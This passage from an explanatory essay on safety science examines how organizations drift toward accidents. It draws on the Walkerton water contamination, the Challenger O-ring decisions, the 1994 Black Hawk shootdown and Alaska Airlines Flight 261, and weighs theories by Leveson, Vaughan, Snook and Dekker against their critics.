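The change of laboratories in 1996 removed a protection, though Leveson and colleagues argue that privatization was not unsafe in itself. A guideline on reporting results had been good enough while government laboratories did the testing, but a private company could reasonably think that the results belonged to its customer. O'Connor concluded that the government should have made reporting compulsory when it closed its own testing service. With such a rule, the health unit would have issued its warning by May 19 and prevented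 hundreds of illnesses.

Some reporting to the ministry continued after the government laboratories withdrew, but for four years it depended on private companies choosing to follow a guideline. Between January and April 2000, the laboratory Walkerton then used told the ministry five times that it had found coliform bacteria, a sign that surface water was getting into the supply. Walkerton happened to change laboratories in the month of the outbreak.

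Some other changes that Leveson and colleagues describe are less convincing as causes. In their main example of asynchronous evolution, the town council kept relying on the utility's commissioners after the commissioners had become less expert and more concerned with budgets. But the utility's records suggested to O'Connor that these commissioners had done the job much as their predecessors did. If so, the council may have long been wrong to rely on the commissioners.

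Leveson and colleagues also say that the growth of factory farming overwhelmed the original safeguards. By 2000 the animals in the surrounding county produced as much waste as 1.6 million people. But O'Connor traced the contamination mainly or entirely to one farm near the well, whose owner had followed accepted practice. The Walkerton Inquiry's *Other Government Policies, Practices, and Procedures* found that the province's farm programs and land use planning were at most remotely connected to the outbreak. The province also transferred many waterworks to local ownership in this period, but Walkerton had always owned its own.

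The inquiry was similarly cautious about a change in Stan Koebel's job. The utility also distributed electricity, and a 1998 law required towns to reorganize that business. Koebel testified that he then went from spending about 20 percent of his time on water to about 5 percent. But the operators' bad practices began years before the law, and no witness said that more time would have led them to follow the rules, so the change is not as clear a case of drift as it looks.

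Walkerton's safety margin was thin from the start. The ministry had known in the late 1970s that surface water could contaminate Well 5, and the false log entries dated back almost to the well's opening. The main change in the 1990s was that somebody outside the utility became less likely to discover the problem and act in time.

### Why nobody put the changes together

Each controller at Walkerton had a process model in which someone else was dealing with the danger. The operators believed the untreated water was safe and often drank it at the wells. The commissioners relied on Stan Koebel, and the council relied on the commissioners. When the local health inspector received a critical inspection report in 1998, he filed it, assuming the ministry would make sure the utility fixed the problems. The ministry accepted the utility's assurances and did not schedule another inspection.

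The health unit had asked in 1996 whether it would still be told about bad test results, and the ministry's local office had assured it that it would. The unit therefore had little reason to worry when no reports came, but their absence could mean either that the water was clean or that the laboratory had stopped reporting. When Leveson and colleagues compared the control structure as designed with the one in place in 2000, they noticed that many of the feedback loops had disappeared.

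Sharing a responsibility made matters worse. Leplat had found this in the steel industry, where 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where different groups worked together, although these areas were a small part of the plant. At one works, nobody repaired a broken signal that was meant to show transport workers the state of the blast furnace, because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to do it. Leveson sees a similar confusion between two sets of controllers in the 1994 shootdown of two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq.

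O'Connor rejected the provincial government's argument at the inquiry that Stan Koebel or his utility had been solely responsible for the outbreak. He called it "simply wrong" because the ministry could have prevented the outbreak by requiring monitors. He also faulted the operators. If Frank Koebel had measured the chlorine each day, the outbreak would very likely have been much smaller, and if his brother Stan had told the truth on May 19, at least 300 to 400 people would probably have escaped illness.

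### Slow rules and rare failures

Controls can also fall behind when everyone is doing their job, because reports take time to travel up a control structure and instructions take time to travel down. An operator may see a change in minutes, but Leveson notes that a standard can take years to develop or revise. She also observes that a basic discovery took about 30 years to become a commercial product in the early twentieth century, but two or three years by the time she was writing, and that the product might be obsolete in five. If a standard takes four years to write and manufacturers replace their products every three, the finished standard will describe equipment they no longer make.

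The usual remedy is to let lower levels decide more, because they get information sooner. When technology is changing quickly, they may have to add to the rules from above or modify them. To do this well, they need a good process model. Walkerton's operators modified the rules, partly because residents complained about the taste of chlorine, but they did not understand what the chlorine protected people from.

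Inspections at Walkerton were also infrequent compared with how quickly contamination could reach residents. The ministry inspected the waterworks in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Its inspectors therefore had no scheduled chance to see the effects of the 1996 changes until about two years later, and after 1998 they had not returned by May 2000. The bacteria probably reached residents within days of the heavy rain.

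The delay in revising standards may grow as a technology matures. Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024) simulated what they call a "confidence trap," in which a lack of disasters makes regulators and operators too trusting. A new aircraft or plant has frequent failures at first, but these become rarer as engineers learn from them. Failures also prompt an industry to revise its standards, so revision slows down. Meanwhile, new components and uses gradually make the existing standards outdated.

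The equations are in a supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*. If F is the number of common failures per month, the time needed to revise standards is 12/F months. Standards also lose 1/120 of their value each month. Let I be the safety level of the industry's standards, on a scale where 1 is ideal, and let S be the level that engineers' current knowledge would support. With the supplement's basic settings, S = 1 − F. Leaving aside the effects of disasters and whistleblowers, the standards change at the rate

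dI/dt = (S − I) × F/12 − I/120

The first term is revision and the second is loss through obsolescence. If the failure rate stays constant, the two eventually balance, and the standards settle at

I = 10F(1 − F) / (1 + 10F)

The table applies this formula to three failure rates.

| Common failures | Time to revise standards | Level that knowledge would support | Level where standards settle |
|---|---|---|---|
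| One every 4 months | 48 months | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| One every 10 months | 120 months | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| One every 20 months | 240 months | 0.95 | 0.32 |

As failures become rarer, engineers know more about safety but the official standards get worse.

In the full simulation, the regulator also comes to trust the operator and agrees to reduce the capacity held in reserve against disasters, while the operator gives up some safety for productivity. With the basic settings, whistleblowers raise the alarm around month 52, and a disaster follows around month 63 or 64. Bhardwaj and Akkermans then raised and lowered each of the 12 most influential settings by 10 percent, and a disaster occurred in all 24 runs.

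Some larger changes prevented a disaster during the ten simulated years. One was reducing the normal level of cooperation between regulator and operator from 0.5 to 0.3 or less. Another was having whistleblowers speak out much earlier, although this meant six rounds of whistleblowing in that time. Doubling the effect of safety knowledge on industry standards also worked, but narrowly, since the capacity to prevent a disaster was 0.45 at the end of the run and the risk it had to contain had reached 0.43. Starting with perfect safety only delayed the disaster, much as Rasmussen would have expected of extra margin.

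According to the supplement, Bhardwaj and Akkermans chose the settings to imitate real cases such as an Alaska Airlines disaster, so the dates don't predict when another industry would have an accident. The theory also fits Walkerton poorly. Ontario improved its standards between 1992 and 1994 without a disaster prompting it, and it did little when bad test results from Walkerton accumulated later in the decade. The model is more relevant to industries such as aviation, where serious warnings are rare.

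### Predicting how people will adapt

Rasmussen's explanation of why defenses decay makes Leveson more hopeful that control structures can keep up with change. He attributes the decay to people's search for cheaper and easier ways to work, which is an optimizing process rather than a random one. An analyst who knows what people are trying to save should therefore be able to predict which way practice will move, and controls might then stop it from moving too far. She thinks people can keep adapting safely as long as they stay within the safety constraints.

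Leveson and colleagues modeled this for Ontario with system dynamics, the method Morrison and Wears later used for Rasmussen's theory. In the Ontario model, some feedback loops weaken the controls over time, while others, such as government oversight, restore them. An accident becomes likely when the restoring loops are too weak. Leveson later applied similar simulations to NASA's safety organization.

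Events in Ontario support the first half of her argument better than the second. Officials did predict what would happen to the reporting of test results. In 1997 the minister of health asked the minister of the environment to propose a law ensuring that the proper authorities heard of bad results. The environment minister declined, saying that the guidelines already covered this. In January 2000 environment ministry staff warned that nothing now ensured that the ministry and local health officers would learn of problems. The government, which was committed to reducing regulation, did not act on the warning.

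Of the four conditions, the province had feedback and the power to pass a law. Leveson and colleagues report that senior decision makers considered the risks manageable, without evidence that anyone had properly assessed them. Their process model was probably wrong, but they also ranked other goals above closer control of drinking water. Better prediction alone would not have changed that ranking.

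Leveson puts even more weight on change in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She writes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, and that most result from changes in the assumptions behind the design's safety. She supports this with examples rather than a count of cases. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

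Workers at Moerdijk had replaced a reactor's catalyst and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene to restart it. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic device then closed the gas outlet, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the flare system, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The designers and operators had believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though special conditions there had prevented an explosion.

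For planned changes, Leveson wants companies to follow their own review procedures more strictly, since these are often skipped or applied loosely. Shell had such procedures but did not use them effectively. For unplanned changes, she proposes leading indicators, which are early measurements of rising risk based on the assumptions in the original hazard analysis. At Moerdijk, one indicator could have been a regular check for changes in the catalyst's composition. To set it up, the analysts would have had to record the old test result as an assumption that might stop being true.

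## Vaughan, Snook and Dekker: departures from the original standard become normal work

Leveson's indicators help only if the people who see a warning still treat it as one. Before many accidents, people inside the organization had seen the evidence for years and considered it ordinary. The British sociologist Barry Turner described this in 1978 and called the time in which such evidence builds up the incubation period. *Drifting into failure* (Pruchnicki and Dekker, 2013) describes it as a period of gradually increasing risk that essentially nobody recognizes. Diane Vaughan, Scott Snook and Sidney Dekker each used a particular accident to explain how competent people get used to such risk.

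### O-ring damage on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had let hot gas leak through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and the gas burned through the booster's wall. In a teleconference the evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to the launch because they worried about how the forecast cold would affect the O-rings, but NASA managers went ahead.

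A presidential commission described managers who broke their own rules under heavy pressure to keep to a schedule. Vaughan, a sociologist, believed this at first and chose the accident as an example of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls giving up this idea in the 13th month of her research. She had closely studied the three most controversial rule violations and found that the managers had complied with NASA's rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews.

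The commission misunderstood NASA's waivers, for example. After extensive O-ring damage on a mission in 1985, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The booster project manager then waived it before each remaining flight up to *Challenger*, although nobody had fixed the problem. Commission members were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore." At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception. The constraint was meant to ensure that this review took place.

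The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters, and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other parts of the shuttle. According to a 1981 NASA document, the shuttle was experimental and some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could. The engineers had to decide before each launch whether the remaining risk was acceptable, so the phrase was a sign that they had followed the safety procedure.

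The decisions about O-rings followed a regular sequence. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of possible danger. Officials acknowledged the increased risk, the engineers analyzed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The first time the engineers accepted damage, they set a numerical standard for how much was tolerable. After the next flight succeeded, their decision became a precedent, and they judged later damage against it. Over the years they accepted more and more erosion, in what Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment." The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had prepared the charts used to justify earlier flights.

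Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers followed the safety protocols but departed from their own earlier view that damage to an O-ring was a sign of danger. An auditor checking for compliance would have found the analyses complete and the waivers signed. People often use the term for habitual rule-breaking, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* comes close to this when it describes departures from safety protocols becoming ingrained.

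### Why the damage kept looking acceptable

The precedents led the work group to believe that the boosters were safe to fly. Vaughan thinks that this belief lasted because of two other conditions, production pressure and what she calls structural secrecy, and that none of the three would have been enough alone.

The production pressure began outside NASA. The White House and Congress cut the shuttle program's budget at the start, and NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to secure further funding. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had usually agreed, though she had expected managers to defend the schedule and engineers to defend safety. Both groups had learned from their engineering training and jobs to expect limited money and to compromise between cost and safety. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on O-ring erosion, because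 a booster whose parachutes failed would sink, which was expensive, while O-ring erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences."

Structural secrecy means that the way an organization is divided up keeps people from understanding a danger, even if nobody hides it. Everyone involved knew about the O-ring damage. But before each flight, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the highest level, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared. Outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

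The damage was also irregular. Several undamaged flights might follow a repair and suggest that it had worked, or engineers might trace the damage to a cause unlikely to recur. Frequent damage came to seem familiar. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the O-rings eroded after a cold launch in January 1985, and managers assumed the seals would work again because they had worked that time.

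The cold forecast for the *Challenger* launch was outside NASA's experience. Earlier flights had given the engineers some idea of how much damage a joint could survive in the conditions they had flown in. Lower temperatures could change that limit, and the earlier flights were a poor guide to how much. Vaughan reconstructed the teleconference from the accounts of all 34 participants and concluded that they had handled the cold as they had handled earlier anomalies. They argued heatedly, but they followed the usual procedures and again expanded the range of acceptable risk.

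Vaughan's account is better supported than the commission's on whether managers broke rules. The commission had three months and searched its database by keyword. Of the 15 working engineers who took part, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Vaughan also sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and most offered only minor corrections. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because her account is much kinder to them than the commission's.

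The one objection came from Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, who told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." She had interpreted the word "catastrophe" in his 1985 memo as a routine label that NASA also applied to more than 700 other shuttle parts. She adds that before the teleconference he too had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. But he eventually refused to accept a further departure from the standard, so the group's beliefs cannot have determined everything its members thought. Vaughan's theory better explains why his objection to the launch failed. In 1996, seven years before NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia*, she warned that the agency's renewed budget pressures could produce another accident.

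### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

At NASA, officials revised the standard in writing. Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, studied what happens when the written rules stay the same but people gradually stop following them. He calls this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." An auditor could in principle detect it by comparing practice with procedure.

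Snook studied the shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994. The pilots of two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both flights.

Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, describes Snook's theory as a cycle of four stages. The stages differ in how much an organization's units depend on one another and in whether people follow the written rules or do what the immediate task seems to require.

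| Stage | Dependence between units | What people act by | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | High | Written rules | Yes |
| Engineered | Low | Written rules | No |
| Applied | Low | The immediate task | Yes |
| Failed | High | The immediate task | No |

People who write safety rules usually plan for the worst case, in which every unit relies on the others. Most working days need much less coordination, so staff who follow the full rules spend effort on steps that seem to achieve nothing. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* describes employees who obey at first to avoid punishment, then start taking shortcuts as they gain experience. These shortcuts suit ordinary work and can last for years. On the rare day when units depend on one another, each assumes that the others are following the written rules, although it has stopped following them itself.

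*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes several ways in which practice in northern Iraq had departed from the general rules. Fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered, but the helicopters often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, before the sweep. One AWACS controller handled aircraft on the way to the zone and another handled those inside. The first controller passed fighters to the second at the border but kept control of the helicopters, probably because they usually stayed near the border only briefly and two handovers seemed wasteful. The helicopters also kept using the radio frequency and identification code meant for outside the zone after they had entered it.

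On April 14 the helicopters flew on from Zakhu toward Irbil, deep inside the zone. Mountains hid them from radar, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. The F-15 pilots' briefing had shown no friendly helicopters in the area that day. The pilots checked the helicopters' identification codes, got only one brief valid reply, at the start of one check, and flew past to identify them by sight. Extra fuel tanks made the Black Hawks resemble the Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used. The wingman radioed "tally two," meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Iraqi.

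Leveson and her co-authors disagree with Snook about the missing handover. He attributes it to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. They reply that the first controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. If they are right, the missing handover is an even better example of practical drift than Snook realized.

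Other parts of the case fit his definition less well. Commanders had officially allowed the early flights to Zakhu, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The operation's commander had heard that the helicopters used the outside frequency as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. AWACS crews also had no written procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone, so their practice had no specific rule to depart from. Some of the trouble therefore came from commanders authorizing exceptions without coordinating them, which is closer to Leveson's asynchronous evolution.

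The commander's own experience misled him. He flew on the helicopters as a passenger and thought the AWACS was tracking them well. He was also an F-16 pilot and saw the helicopters' schedules at his squadron's briefings, so he assumed every squadron received them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron, which flew higher, had not asked for them.

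Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, reports from Snook's book that headquarters in Europe issued new rules in documents several inches thick after the shootdown. Bisbey points out that this reaction restarts the cycle. Thicker rules fit an ordinary day even worse, so staff have more reason to depart from them.

Dekker, a human factors researcher, adds that strict obedience to procedures can also be dangerous. He cites an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The co-pilot suggested descending rapidly and dumping fuel early, but the captain wanted to complete the smoke checklists first. The fire spread and all 229 people on board died. The crew could not have known whether a faster descent would work, and if they had tried it and crashed, investigators might have blamed them for abandoning the checklists. Dekker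 advises finding out why practice differs from procedure before ordering people to comply, and training them to judge when to adapt.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Dekker's main example of "drift into failure" is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 series aircraft that crashed into the Pacific off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people on board. Pilots adjust the angle of this aircraft's horizontal tail with a motor that turns a long upright screw, called a jackscrew, through a nut. The nut's threads are softer than the screw's and wear away first, especially without enough grease. On Flight 261 the nut's threads gave way, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

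The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication by the airline. It listed three contributing factors: Alaska's longer intervals between lubrications, its longer intervals between checks for wear, and the MD-80's lack of a fail-safe mechanism to prevent a catastrophe if the nut lost its threads completely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved both of the longer intervals.

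In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker describes how the lubrication interval grew from 300 flight hours to 2,550 "step by step; decision by decision." The table lists the intervals in the manufacturer's documents and the airline's maintenance records. Airlines group maintenance tasks into frequent, light A checks, heavier B checks and much heavier C checks.

| Date | Lubrication interval (flight hours) | How it was set |
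|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 300–350 | Douglas, the manufacturer, in its original certification documents |
| Later | 600–900 | Douglas's first maintenance planning document |
| March 1985 | 700 | Alaska: every second B check |
| March 1987 | 500 | Every B check, with B checks now 500 hours apart |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | Every eighth A check, after Alaska abolished B checks |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | Still every eighth A check, with A checks further apart |
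| December 1994 | 1,600 | The same, with A checks further apart again |
| July 1996 | About 2,550 | A separate task every 8 months, with no limit in hours |

Dekker gives the interval for 1987 as 1,000 hours, but it was 500 in the airline's records. Alaska therefore lubricated more often for a year before it began lubricating less often. It also never used the 300-hour interval from which Dekker measures the drift. Alaska's interval still grew about fivefold from its lowest point over nine years.

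In 1991 and 1994 the airline lengthened the interval between A checks, which also lengthened the interval between jackscrew lubrications. The records of those changes contain no separate decision about how much grease a jackscrew needed. The final step lengthened the lubrication interval by almost 60 percent, so not every step was small.

Dekker's series for the wear check also needs a correction. He starts it at 2,500 hours, which was the interval between C checks. According to Alaska's records, the wear check was due at every second C check in 1985, or every 5,000 hours. Mechanics measured wear as the play between nut and screw, and had to replace the assembly if the play exceeded 0.040 inch. In the table below, the third column applies the average wear rate that MD-80 operators reported in 1991, 0.0013 inch per 1,000 hours. The fourth applies the rate of a badly worn nut that another airline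 reported in 1990, 0.0057 inch per 1,000 hours.

| Date | Wear-check interval (flight hours) | Wear between checks at the average rate (inches) | Wear between checks at the fast rate (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| July 1988 | About 6,400 | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| April 1996 | About 9,550 | 0.012 | 0.054 |

At the average rate, a nut that just passed at 0.040 inch would reach only about 0.052 inch by the next check, even with the longest interval. A manager at Boeing, which took over the manufacturer in 1997, later testified that at 0.080 inch the threads were still five times stronger than the largest load they had to bear. But at the fast rate, the same nut would reach 0.094 inch by the next check.

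Part of this growth happened without a decision. From 1988 the airline set the wear check at every 26 months, without a limit in flight hours. Its aircraft then flew about 246 hours a month, but by 1996 they were flying about 318. So the flight hours in a 26-month interval had risen from 6,400 to about 8,280 before Alaska extended the interval to 30 months. About three-fifths of the increase between 1988 and 1996 came from busier aircraft.

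### Who approved the longer intervals

The FAA's inspector for Alaska accepted the 1996 lubrication interval because new guidance from committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines allowed a longer one, of 3,600 hours or 15 months. The committees had moved lubrication to the C check with a large package of other tasks, without analyzing each task separately. They did not consider Douglas's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours or consult the aircraft's design engineers, who did not know about the change.

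The airline justified its longer C-check interval, which also set how often wear was checked, with data from five aircraft in a fleet of just over 40. It reviewed the faults mechanics had found during those aircraft's C checks and identified two lubrication tasks that needed to stay more frequent, neither of them for the jackscrew. The FAA approved the extension about a month later.

A record of wear on each aircraft might have warned somebody, but nobody had to keep one, and mechanics could pass a jackscrew that was within limits without writing down the measurement. The measurement was also unreliable. Investigators found that tools Alaska had made for the check did not match the manufacturer's drawings and sometimes gave readings up to about 0.005 inch lower than Boeing's. The airline maintained that Douglas had made the tool it used on the accident aircraft.

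Mechanics last checked that aircraft's jackscrew for wear in September 1997, at Oakland. Their first reading was exactly 0.040 inch, which the rules allowed in service. Oakland had no replacement in stock. The airline released the aircraft after six days, several shift changes and a second, more favorable reading. "So far so good," someone wrote in the notes for the next shift. The jackscrew failed a little over two years later, before its next wear check.

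The work had also moved away from what the manufacturer intended. Boeing estimated that lubricating the jackscrew properly took 4.5 person-hours, but the mechanic who last did it on the accident aircraft, in San Francisco, thought it took about an hour. Mechanics there usually worked outdoors in the evening from the basket of a lift truck, and he wore a head lamp to see. When investigators asked how he knew he had applied enough grease, he answered, "I don't." The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that should have carried grease to the threads.

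Longer intervals made poor lubrication more dangerous. If mechanics missed one lubrication, the jackscrew went 1,400 hours without fresh grease in 1985 and about 5,100 hours by 1996. Dekker thinks something like this happened, because the recovered jackscrew showed no evidence of adequate grease from the previous lubrication.

The interval alone does not explain the crash, though. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) compared airlines' inspection results after the crash. US Airways used the same 2,500-hour interval and had no reportable problems among its 62 aircraft of the type. Alaska had six among 34, and five of those failed the wear test. Some other difference at Alaska, such as less thorough greasing, must have mattered as well.

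Dekker writes of the longer wear-check intervals, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." That may be fair for the intervals, but in 1997 Alaska also changed the type of grease without the required approval of its own control board, and its managers could not later explain how this happened. The manufacturer had not finished testing the new grease and had warned that some parts might need lubricating more often. The NTSB did not list the grease among the causes, but the change makes it harder to see the airline's maintenance program as simply normal work.

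The insiders also had more warning than Dekker's account suggests. In a September 1991 letter, the manufacturer repeated its advice to airlines to lubricate every 600 hours, and Alaska's maintenance department received it. Alaska was then lubricating every 1,200 hours, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the board found the FAA had repeatedly allowed such extensions without good reason, and that its surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years.

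### Dekker's features of drift

In his 2011 book *Drift into Failure*, Dekker lists five features of drift, and his earlier analysis of Flight 261 contains examples of nearly all of them.

Scarcity and competition make organizations choose between safety and efficiency every day. Like Rasmussen, Dekker regards this pressure as the main cause of drift, and he thinks every organization faces it, including regulators.

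Drift also happens in small steps. People judge each new interval against the previous one, so they can easily overlook how far they have moved from the original standard. Dekker doubts that incident reports would reveal drift, because mechanics do not report working in the dark if they do so every night.

He calls the third feature sensitive dependence on initial conditions, meaning that an early choice can have large effects much later. The DC-8 had two jackscrews, but Douglas gave its successor, the DC-9, only one, with a tube running through it as a backup. The MD-80 inherited this design, so decades later its safety depended on how well mechanics greased a single nut.

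Unruly technology behaves in ways its designers did not foresee. Within about a year of the DC-9's first flights, operators reported jackscrews wearing much faster than Douglas had predicted. Engineers changed the materials and introduced the wear check, but they were still learning what maintenance the part needed.

The last feature is that the protective structure contributes to the drift. The committees, inspectors and approval procedures meant to keep the aircraft safe also produced the longer intervals. Each approval gave the airline reason to think somebody had examined the risk.

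The five features describe the Alaska case well, but they are too general to identify drift on their own. Nearly every organization has limited money and changes its methods in small steps, and most complicated machines behave in ways their designers didn't expect. A manager who found all five in an organization would still not know how much safety margin was left.

### Where Dekker parts from Leveson

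Dekker agrees with much of Leveson's theory. He thinks her control loops describe drift better than the familiar picture of holes in layers of defense, because it does not explain how a hole forms. He also shares her view that controllers act on outdated models. After a long period without jackscrew accidents, a maintenance committee could conclude that its controls were working, even though the aircraft had been safe for other reasons.

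He is more skeptical of her hierarchy of controllers, whose levels he calls "constructions of a human mind looking for answers to particular questions." Maintenance committees brought together the regulator, the manufacturers and the airlines, so their members probably would not have thought of themselves as controlling a level below them. He also thinks control works upward, since an airline that does not record how fast its jackscrews wear limits what the regulator can decide.

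The 1996 extension is good evidence for his point. According to the FAA official who chaired the review board for the MD-80, data from the airlines and the manufacturer supported the new guidance. The FAA's inspector then used the guidance to judge a request from one of those airlines. The inspector's review would look like an independent check from above in a diagram of the hierarchy, but it rested partly on the industry's own belief that nothing was going wrong.

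Leveson mainly looks for controls that were missing, weak or out of date. The committees Dekker describes were active and did their assigned work, and he argues that this work helped move the aircraft past the safety boundary. He therefore sees some irony in the official conclusion that a part with no adequate backup needs a thorough system of maintenance and inspection, since the investigators had just documented how such a system failed.

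Yet Leveson's approach is more useful for deciding what to change. She would probably attribute the same events to poor communication between the aircraft's designers and the people who maintained it, and would require the designers to review any longer maintenance interval. Dekker wants organizations to monitor how they are adapting to pressure, but he says little about who should do this or what they should measure. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to lubricate the jackscrew every 650 hours, check it every 2,000 hours and report the measurements to Boeing. These ordinary regulatory controls finally gave the manufacturer a record of how fast the nuts were wearing.

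## Is drift a general tendency or a pattern seen only after accidents?

Researchers studied Bhopal, Walkerton, *Challenger*, the Black Hawks and Flight 261 because people had died. An airline that lengthened its maintenance intervals and never lost an aircraft would not prompt a public inquiry or a book. Yet Rasmussen and Dekker describe drift as a general effect of scarcity and cost pressure on organizations. Skeptics reply that a collection of disasters cannot support so broad a claim, and some would drop the concept altogether.

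### Looking back from the accident

Suppose that 1,000 plants each start with a safety margin of 10 units, and that every month each plant gains or loses one unit on the toss of a coin. Within five years, about 200 will have lost their whole margin, even though nothing pushes them in that direction. An investigator who visits only those 200 will find that every one lost its 10 units through small steps, none of which looked important. The other 800 will have gained 2.5 units on average, but the investigator has no reason to visit them and may conclude that plants generally lose margin as they age.

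The individual steps raise a similar problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 plants have stretched a maintenance interval. If the longer interval doesn't affect safety, about 90 percent of accidents will happen at those plants. If it triples the risk, about 96 percent will. An investigator could hardly distinguish these two situations from accident reports alone, but could by comparing plants that had accidents with plants that didn't. The comparison of Alaska Airlines with US Airways after Flight 261 was a small example of this approach.

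Hindsight also affects which changes an account of drift includes. An airline makes hundreds of changes in a decade, and after a crash investigators look for the ones that could have led to it. For example, the lubrication intervals Dekker lists rise more steadily than those in Alaska Airlines' own records.

Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, call accidents the most interesting and least useful things for safety researchers to study. Researchers nearly always depend on evidence that investigators have already filtered and interpreted, and each accident is complicated enough to fit several theories. They add that studying an accident can't show what made it unusual. A mechanic greasing a jackscrew by the light of a head lamp sounds alarming in a crash report, but someone would have to visit other airlines' hangars at night to find out whether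 it was unusual.

John Stoop objects to the concept itself in *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018). He thinks that explaining an accident as drift assumes somebody had defined a rational, optimal way of working in advance, which operators or managers then violated. He calls drift a "mystifying construct" that leaves out engineering design principles, democratic participation and the social and economic reasons people have for optimizing their work.

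The rules may have been poor from the start, which is a good objection to measuring drift by distance from the rulebook. This objection applies most to Snook's theory and less to that of Rasmussen, who measured distance from the safety boundary and never assumed that people followed the rules.

### Organizations that stayed safe

Commercial aviation is the skeptics' best example of an industry that became safer under competition. By the industry's own figures, the world's airlines had 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2019, a rate 60 percent lower than in 2001. If cost pressure always used up safety margins faster than anyone could restore them, the rate should not have fallen.

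These figures are consistent with Dekker's description of drift as a "large category of residual risk in aerospace," meaning risk that remains in an already very safe system. Better aircraft, navigation and training can make the industry safer overall even if some airlines drift and lose part of the gain. But showing that the category is large would require counting how many accidents began with drift, which case studies cannot do.

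Other researchers looked for organizations that had stayed safe. They were responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued after Three Mile Island that some systems are bound to have accidents because their parts interact in unforeseeable ways and trouble spreads quickly between them. Such an accident would not require drift. The researchers studied what they called high-reliability organizations, including two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, and concluded that people can run demanding systems with very few accidents. According to Haavik's summary in *Debates and politics in safety science* (2021), they do so because staff back one another up and because, in a crisis, the organization can switch from central control to letting the people on the spot decide.

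Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that we can learn much about riskier systems from these cases. Roberts, one of the researchers who studied the cases, defined a high-reliability organization as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson reply that almost any organization still allowed to operate would meet this definition. Most airlines would meet it even on the day before a crash.

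They also think the chosen organizations had an easier task than NASA. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when commanders could cancel or delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes, and by their account it had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. The space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, for a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

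These studies have the reverse of the selection problem that skeptics raise, because the researchers picked organizations that had succeeded. They are still evidence against the idea that every organization drifts. But Rasmussen would have expected little migration on a peacetime carrier, where safe landings are the main goal and nobody has to make a profit. The studies don't show whether the same habits would protect the margin at an airline that was losing money. Haavik also mentions a criticism that the studies did not account for the effect of public attention, and that accidents may return once that attention fades.

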